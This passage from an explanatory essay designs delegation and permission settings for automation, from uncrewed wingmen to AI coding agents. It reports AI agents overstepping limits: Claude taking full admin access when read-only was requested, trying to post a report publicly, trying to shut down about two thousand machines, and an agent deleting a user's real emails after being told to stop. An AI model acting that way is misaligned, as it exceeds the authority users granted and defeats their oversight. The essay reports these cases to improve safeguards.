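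People do take some requests for approval seriously. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual actions. Plans come up less often than individual actions, cover more of the work and are in ordinary language. But rejecting a plan is also how a user asks for changes, so many rejections probably reflect taste. They show that people read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

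Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were also less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review. Having something concrete to check may help developers review more closely, or careful developers may both inspect diffs and review sensitive actions.

### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared the habits of new and experienced users at a time when Claude Code still started in manual mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also stopped the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

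Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, because a user who approves each step can stop a mistake by refusing and has less need to interrupt. The company acknowledges other explanations, including that experienced users may attempt harder work, which needs more correction. Counting by turns is also a problem, because if a turn without approval prompts contains more actions than a turn with them, experienced users could interrupt more often per turn and still check fewer actions. People who trusted the agent least may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

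The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. The most common reason for interrupting is to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These are mostly ordinary problems with the work, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how well users guard against dangerous actions.

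Users are more active once a turn is over. In the real coding sessions recorded by *SWE-chat* (2026), users of Claude Code interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, mostly by asking for corrections after the agent had finished. Even people who left all the coding to the agent did this. Correcting the agent afterwards works well for a badly written function, which it can rewrite in a minute, but is too late for a deleted database or a password posted on a public website.

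Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that users want fewer, better-placed questions. About two-thirds wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Developers also differ a good deal in how much they delegate. Wu and colleagues analysed ratings for eleven activities, such as testing and planning, and found that differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Most of the rest is unexplained. A designer who picked one level for each activity would ignore the larger of these two influences. This is a reason to let users change the setting, even if most never will.

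### Directing uncrewed wingmen

Combat pilots may soon have to give this kind of permission to other aircraft. Several air forces are developing uncrewed wingmen, which fly alongside a crewed fighter, carry sensors or weapons, and take directions from the pilot. The pilot has to fly, fight and supervise at the same time, a much heavier load than a programmer's.

Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines how this might work with the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft of the Royal Australian Air Force. A group of F-35As and Ghost Bats is attacking enemy air defences when a new missile threat appears. The Ghost Bat recommends changing the formation and pointing its sensors elsewhere. The mission commander checks the recommendation against the mission's priorities, sets limits and authorizes the Ghost Bats to make the detailed manoeuvres themselves, but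 keeps control of any use of weapons.

One approval covers many small movements, much like calling a play. The wingman is semi-automatic when it proposes the change and automatic while it flies the manoeuvres, and it never has authority over weapons. No single label therefore fits the aircraft, although each of Taylor's categories describes part of the arrangement. The scenario is hypothetical and leaves out the time the commander would need to read the recommendation while avoiding missiles.

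Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) argue in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, a report from the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies in the United States, that pilots can't say precisely what autonomy they need and that engineers often can't turn what pilots want into a design. They propose two descriptions of the same aircraft, one for pilots and one for engineers.

The "Warfighter View" divides the work into three categories. Core functions keep the aircraft flying and navigating. Mission functions include managing sensors, releasing weapons and carrying out tactics. Teaming functions let the aircraft work with others. Each category has five levels of autonomy. The "Engineer View" then lists what each function must accomplish at its chosen level and the hardware, software and data it needs.

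A wingman might fly and navigate at a high level of autonomy, for example, while needing close direction to release weapons. With one level per category, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible profiles. That is far too many for a pilot to choose between in flight, but the scheme is for writing requirements, which a team has months to do.

Penney and colleagues say they based the Warfighter View on how combat pilots think during a mission, and Penney flew F-16s. If they are right, pilots sort automation first by the job it does, whereas Taylor thought pilots sorted it by how much permission it needs. Both could be true, since a pilot could divide the work into flying, fighting and teamwork and then ask who decides in each. But Penney and colleagues present their categories as a framework and don't report asking a sample of pilots to sort anything, so how pilots classify automation remains about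 as uncertain as Taylor left it.

### Keeping to the setting

Every arrangement described so far assumes that the system obeys its setting. A system that acts without waiting for an answer isn't semi-automatic, whatever its display shows. Engineers can check this fairly directly in a conventional autopilot by testing the rules that switch it between modes. But an AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, and some may go beyond what the user meant to allow.

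Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it doesn't reliably stay within the scope its users have authorized. Permission settings, simple or complicated, couldn't fix that by themselves, because they only show the user what the agent is supposed to do.

Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices. In one, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The third was an attempt to shut down processes on about two thousand machines or groups of programs ("pods"), which would have destroyed work in progress. Auto mode's reviewing model stopped all three. In the first two cases, the goal was legitimate but the method went too far, and a user approving the task could easily miss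 that.

The sandbox deals with part of this problem. If the operating system blocks network access, the agent can't publish a report over the network, however it interprets the request. OpenAI says that Codex users rely on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions. Claude Code's deny rules similarly block the listed actions in every mode, including bypass.

But an agent can stay within a boundary and still do something the user didn't want. If it has permission to edit a project folder, for example, it can rewrite the wrong file in that folder. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 51% said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for, compared with 34% who had stepped in over a risky or destructive command. Auto GCAS's limit is easier to keep, because engineers can compare each pull-up with the aircraft's height, speed and path and decide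 whether it was needed. The rule "Change only what I asked for" is just as short, but checking it requires knowing what the user had in mind.

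## Designing a delegation interface from this evidence

No experiment has yet shown how many settings a delegation interface should offer. The existing evidence still rules out some designs and suggests which choices need the most testing before release.

### Which settings to offer

A designer could reasonably start with Taylor's three categories, the veto rule and a way to switch the help off. The designer might label the controls with the names in the table.

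| Setting | What the system does | If the user does nothing | What the user needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Nothing happens | That the help is off |
| Advise | Gives information or suggests an action | Nothing happens | The suggestion and the facts behind it |
| Ask | Proposes an action and waits for a yes | The request lapses | The action, everything else it will change, and when the request lapses |
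| Countdown | Announces an action and takes it when time runs out | The system acts | The action, the time left and a stop button |
| Auto | Acts, then reports | The system acts | What it did, and how to stop or undo it |

The case for separating Ask from Countdown is fairly strong. When the user is too busy to respond, Ask waits and Countdown acts, and airline pilots preferred one or the other depending on urgency and workload. New designs still blur the two. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapts an eight-level NASA scale for uncrewed naval vessels. It calls one mode "human-approved execution", but in that mode the vessel also acts if a visible timer runs out. An officer who reads that label and turns to the radio could easily believe that the vessel will wait for approval.

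*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found a similar problem in tests of five commercial AI agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval" it sometimes acted without asking, for example to create an email draft, so a user who wanted to approve every action had no setting for that. Three settings are easy to remember, but "Needs approval" could mean either that the chatbot would ask or that it would go ahead. Michael and Roesner couldn't see inside the products, which also change quickly, so their finding supports giving each setting one meaning more than it supports any particular number of settings.

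One objection is that these five positions are nearly the same as PACT's six levels. They leave out only the level at which the computer advises on request, and they have plainer names. A designer could go further and hide any setting that a mission doesn't use. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley signed as the US Air Force's chief scientist, advises designers to avoid adding modes and to make the active one obvious. This advice is sound and comes from long experience, but it doesn't establish whether five positions are too many.

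### One setting for each group of tasks

A single setting for the whole system would bring back the ladder that airlines gave up. A separate setting for every task risks the mode confusion that appeared in the drone experiments when related tasks had different levels. One setting for each group of tasks with similar consequences is a compromise.

Van Tuijn's team built one interface in which the system proposed tasks and the human picked, and another in which the human set goals and the system acted on them. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario with rising time pressure, and neither interface was clearly better throughout. Two more experts then tried a mixed version, and the evaluations favoured different levels of automation for different stages of a decision. This evidence is only four people's opinions, and the team lists mode confusion among the disadvantages of the mixed design.

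It is sensible to group actions by whether the user can undo them. In the interviews and survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about this as well as about scope and risk. But grouping actions by their consequences doesn't account for what the user wanted. A taxi the user requested and an airport lounge pass nobody requested are both purchases, so they go in the same group.

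### What silence should mean

Countdown suits a task if doing nothing is usually worse than a wrong action and the user has time to read the proposal and stop it. A designer can measure the second condition. Suppose 95 of 100 pilots in a busy simulator can read a proposal and press stop within 14 seconds. A 20-second countdown then gives nearly all of them a real veto. If the task allows only a five-second countdown, the designer should label it Auto, because that is too short to give nearly all of them a real veto.

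The placement of the veto has the weakest support of all these decisions. The support comes from pilots' stated preferences and from reasoning about pilots who can't respond. The main objection is that nobody has measured how often busy crews miss the chance to veto. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist would let a system act by itself only when the human can't take part, when there is too little time, or when a serious event such as a collision is imminent.

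Under Ask, a request that gets no answer should lapse, but the system then needs something safe to do. Schutte, Goodrich and Williams describe a NASA cockpit concept that handles this in *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*. The automation flies along a known segment, such as an airway, and the pilot makes the change to the next one. The pilot gets a reminder before the change and another when it is due. If the pilot does nothing, the automation makes the planned change and sounds a warning that takes effort to silence. If the pilot misses the following change too, the automation sends an emergency signal and heads for the nearest acceptable airport. If there is no plan to follow, it picks a connecting published route or, if there is none, holds height and heading.

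The warning takes effort to silence so that pilots won't leave every change to the automation. Schutte and colleagues tested a simplified version of the design with 24 experienced pilots without instrument ratings. The pilots noticed an automation failure sooner than they did with full automation, and reported less mental demand and effort than in manual flight. However, the experiment compared whole designs, so the rules about silence may have had little effect on the results.

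### Feedback and changes of setting

The table gives the minimum feedback for each setting. For Advise, it also matters whether the human or the computer plans first. According to the chief scientist's report, systems that criticize a plan the human has already made work much better than ones that recommend a plan first. A pilot could draw a route and have the computer predict its fuel use and risk. However, a pilot in a hurry may not have time to make a plan for the computer to criticize.

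Users also need to know when a system has stopped monitoring. Gawron describes a wind shear warning on the DC-9 that switched off for seven seconds while the flaps moved. One DC-9 met severe wind shear during that time and crashed at Charlotte in July 1994. A crew can't hear the difference between a warning that is switched off and one that has detected nothing. But status messages can distract users, and the pilots who tested the talking checklist assistant disliked its narration. A designer could use sound only for actions that the user can still stop, or for a loss of protection, and put routine reports in a silent list.

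The user should normally be the one to change a setting, within limits agreed beforehand. Shively, Lachter and colleagues call such an arrangement a working agreement in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. It packages goals, procedures and responsibilities so that people can write it at a desk and put it into force quickly in flight. For example, the automation might follow a route by itself unless it detects a hazard, and then need the pilot's confirmation to continue. PACT's contracts did much the same for single tasks.

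If the automation detects that the pilot is overloaded and takes over some work, it has to notify the pilot, which adds to the load. Shively and colleagues suggest that the pilot could start the change by voice, button or dial, and so control the timing and know that it has happened. They offer this as an idea for research and haven't tested it, and the pilots who most need help may be too busy to press anything. That is a good reason to make the change require only one press, and to agree before flight on a few cases in which the automation takes over without the pilot starting it.

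The announcement of a level change should include what will now happen if the pilot doesn't respond, for example "Re-routes now go ahead unless you stop them." The Cognitive Cockpit's assistant left this out when it changed levels. Some tasks should also have a lock, as van Tuijn's team proposes, so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission.

Users must also be able to take permission back. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. Only six of the 21 research designs they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

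### Two uncrewed aircraft

Suppose a fighter pilot directs two uncrewed aircraft, Alpha and Bravo, searching a valley for missile launchers. They can also re-route and jam radar. Both aircraft share one setting for each task, and the pilot agrees to the full table of settings before take-off.

| Task | Normal | Busy | Link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: fly the pattern and point the cameras | Auto | Auto | Continue for five minutes, then fly home |
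| Re-route around a threat or storm | Ask | Countdown, 20 seconds | Auto, inside an agreed corridor |
| Jam a radar | Ask, locked | Ask, locked | Stop jamming and don't restart |

Searching is automatic because a badly aimed camera does little harm. Re-routing starts on Ask because the pilot may know where other friendly aircraft are going. Jamming stays on Ask because it can irreversibly reveal the aircraft to the enemy. The rule for a lost link follows the intent of a US Defense Department directive. According to the chief scientist's report, the directive bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from selecting and engaging new targets when communications fail. Lawyers would have to decide whether a jammer counts as a weapon.

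The pilot starts the mission by calling a play, "search valley", which also activates the working agreement. Over the next 20 minutes, the aircraft make 12 small changes to the search pattern and list them without alerting the pilot. They also send three re-route requests, and the pilot answers each one.

Then enemy fighters appear, and the pilot presses a "busy" button on the throttle. A voice announces that re-routes will now go ahead unless the pilot stops them. Three more re-routes come up. The pilot stops one that would take Bravo across the pilot's own path and lets the other two run. Bravo also asks twice to jam a radar. The pilot approves the first request but misses the second. Because jamming is still set to Ask, Bravo flies on without it, and the enemy could shoot it down.

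Next, Bravo's link fails. The panel shows when contact ended and where Bravo should be under the agreed plan. It greys out Bravo's controls because they no longer work. The chief scientist's report recommends that a system acting by itself display its behaviour clearly and allow manual override, but neither is possible without a link. The pilot has to predict Bravo's actions from the agreed plan and a clock, so the plan for a lost link must be short enough to remember. When the link returns, Bravo keeps to that plan until the pilot takes back control. SAFEdeck has a similar rule, under which the automation normally keeps control until somebody is there to receive it.

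After the fight, the pilot presses the busy button again. In all, the pilot has acted nine times:

- once to call the play
- three times to answer re-route requests
- twice to switch the busy settings on and off
- once to stop a re-route
- once to approve jamming
- once to take Bravo back

If the pilot had needed to answer all 20 proposals, the total would have been 22, including the play and Bravo's return. The count of nine slightly understates the pilot's work, because the pilot also had to look at the two re-routes that went ahead.

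### The same mission with six levels

The pilot could also run this mission with PACT's six levels. Searching would be at level 5, jamming at level 3, and re-routing at level 3, moving to level 4 when the pilot is busy. If both aircraft shared their levels and one button switched them to the busy settings, the pilot would still act nine times. If the pilot had to change the level on each aircraft separately, switching to the busy settings and back would take four presses instead of two, for a total of 11 actions.

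The number of possible configurations depends much more on sharing than on the number of levels.

| | Aircraft share each setting | Each aircraft has its own |
|---|---|---|
| Five positions (Off and four settings) | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 15,625 |
| Six PACT levels | 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 | 46,656 |

Starting from the largest figure, removing one level leaves about a third of the configurations, while sharing the settings leaves one in 216.

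With a shared setting, the pilot can't put Alpha on Countdown and keep Bravo on Ask. That would matter if Bravo were flying close to friendly aircraft, so the design needs a way to make an exception.

### An agent with files, email and payments

The same settings can govern an AI agent that helps someone to plan a work trip.

| Group of actions | Normal | User busy | User away |
|---|---|---|---|
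| Edit files in one folder, keeping old versions | Auto | Auto | Auto |
| Send email | Ask | Countdown of ten minutes, for known contacts only | Save as drafts |
| Make payments or delete files permanently | Ask, locked | Ask, locked | Wait |

An absent user is equivalent to a lost link. Unlike Bravo, the agent can usually stop and wait without running out of fuel. A ten-minute countdown on email is also acceptable, since few messages about a trip are too urgent to wait that long.

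The best evidence against this design comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

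The group with standing rules stopped 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with the reviewing model. The difference between 40% and 54% wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People in the group with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. For example, 61% of those who saw the request for a $25 lounge pass approved it, compared with 32% in the group that decided on every action.

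Yan compared whole designs, so the reason isn't clear. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. The session involved no real money and took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens when somebody has to approve hundreds of actions. But the table above also sets rules by consequence, so it could fail in the same way.

A better prompt might help. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user requested. The prompt could show the two together: "You asked for a taxi to the airport. This buys a lounge pass." The user could then check the purchase against the request, though someone still needs to test whether people read the prompt.

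### User roles as a first screen

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from the user's role instead of the type of action, and describes five roles. An operator plans and gets help from the agent on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An approver deals only with obstacles and actions that need sign-off, and can name some of those actions beforehand. An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off.

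A role covers a whole job, so it can combine several settings, each for one kind of action. An approver, for instance, might have files on Auto and payments on Ask. The first screen could therefore offer roles as named bundles of settings, and the user could then adjust one or two. The names would need testing, since the developers who tried out Wu's survey found the same five roles hard to interpret. Roles may work better for people who have time to look up a definition, such as risk officers using *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels to help organizations judge how strictly to govern their agents.

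### Where the analogy breaks

Engineers can list nearly everything that Alpha and Bravo can do, but an AI agent may discover new tools while it works, and something has to decide which group each tool belongs to. Yan had a language model sort 100 tools it hadn't seen before. The model agreed with human reviewers on the main action for 90% of the tools and on the complete set of actions for 69%. In a simulation based on all 120 labelled tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. The sample deliberately included difficult tools, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. Even so, a lock on payments shouldn't depend only on this kind of sorting. A low spending limit on the payment card would still apply if the model mislabelled a tool.

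The jobs are also more open-ended. "Search valley" ends when the aircraft have covered the valley, but "sort out my trip" could include buying insurance, posting publicly about the journey and looking through the user's bank account. Telling an agent its limits doesn't reliably contain it either. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. This is another reason for enforced limits such as a sandbox.

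An agent can also make far more requests than the automation in the aircraft example, where approving everything was tiresome but possible. If an agent takes 400 actions in a day and each approval needs eight seconds, approving everything would take about 53 minutes. Putting a tenth of the actions on Ask would cut this to just over five minutes. The designer therefore has to decide which few requests are worth the user's attention.

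### Finer control underneath

Some users have good reasons to want more than five positions. A mission planner with an hour at a desk can set a corridor, a minimum height and a fuel reserve for each aircraft. A company's security staff may want precise rules about which files an agent can send to which addresses. Michael and Roesner describe AgentSpec, a research system that lets users write their own permission rules in code. An expert might find that quicker than clicking through menus.

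The chief scientist's report describes a range of control from manual flying, through programmed steps and plays, to setting goals. Workload should generally fall as commands become broader, but people who line up many tasks in advance become less aware of what is happening. An expert who notices something odd therefore needs access to the details.

A layered design can serve both kinds of user. The top layer shows the groups and their settings. One tap opens the limits, such as the length of a countdown or a spending cap. A second tap opens the exceptions, the log and the reasons for each action. Working agreements can sit in the middle layer. Shively's team suggests limiting new route proposals to those that save enough cost or risk, or letting the automation make small deviations by itself. If three of the six re-routes in the example were under two miles, letting the automation handle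 those could halve the interruptions.

A lower layer can make the top one misleading, as hidden exceptions did with "Needs approval". Hidden exceptions are dangerous even if they only make the system more cautious, because a pilot who expects an aircraft to turn could lose it if it waits instead. Every exception should therefore appear in the top layer, for example as "Re-route: Countdown (Bravo: Ask)". If the exceptions no longer fit on the panel, the designer has probably chosen the wrong groups.

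### Testing before release

Testers should first check what the system can do alone. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts tasks without help. Testers then add approvals, advice and finally shared work until the agent reaches a required success rate. This would show where the agent needs human help. It would also give the highest autonomy rating to an agent that succeeds alone, which seems to conflict with their argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. Even an agent that needs no help can confuse the person responsible for it.

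The main test should be whether users can predict the system's next action. The tester pauses a realistic task and asks, "If you do nothing for the next minute, what will Bravo do?" The aircraft example needs nine versions of this question, one for each of the three tasks under each condition (normal, busy and lost-link). Users should answer some with the panel visible, which tests the labels, and others with it covered, which tests their memory. The tester should repeat the questions ten minutes after a change of setting, when the announcement is no longer fresh in users' minds.

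A small trial can expose a bad label, but it can't prove that a label is safe. If 60 people each answer a question once and nobody gets it wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, which may be too high for jamming or payments.

The same sessions can supply the other measurements:

| What to test | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Whether approval protects the user | Plant a few bad proposals among many good ones, then count the bad ones that get through and the good ones that users refuse |
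| Whether the veto is real | Interrupt users with a radio call or another job, and time how long they take to read a proposal and stop it |
| Whether users notice a change | Change a setting, then ask which one is active |
| Whether the system obeys | Compare every logged action with the setting at that moment, including after the user has withdrawn a permission |
| Whether the controls save work | Compare the time spent on settings and prompts with the time needed to do the task by hand |

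Testers should also ask users what annoyed them. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 people who knew chatbots but were new to delegating to an agent, aims to distinguish dissatisfaction with an agent's mistakes from dissatisfaction with it exceeding its authority. These problems need different fixes, because a more accurate agent may still do things nobody requested.

One session isn't enough, because early results may not last. Gawron cites an experiment with 24 students in which adaptive automation improved performance significantly only in the early trials. Users may also stop reading prompts after a few weeks without problems, so the testers should bring the same people back after a month of ordinary use and plant another bad proposal. They should also run the same tests on a six-level version, with the tasks grouped in the same way.

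The team should decide before testing which results would delay the release. If users can't predict what Countdown will do, the designer should first reword it or lengthen the window. If users still can't predict it, the designer should remove the setting and move each task that used it to Ask or Auto.
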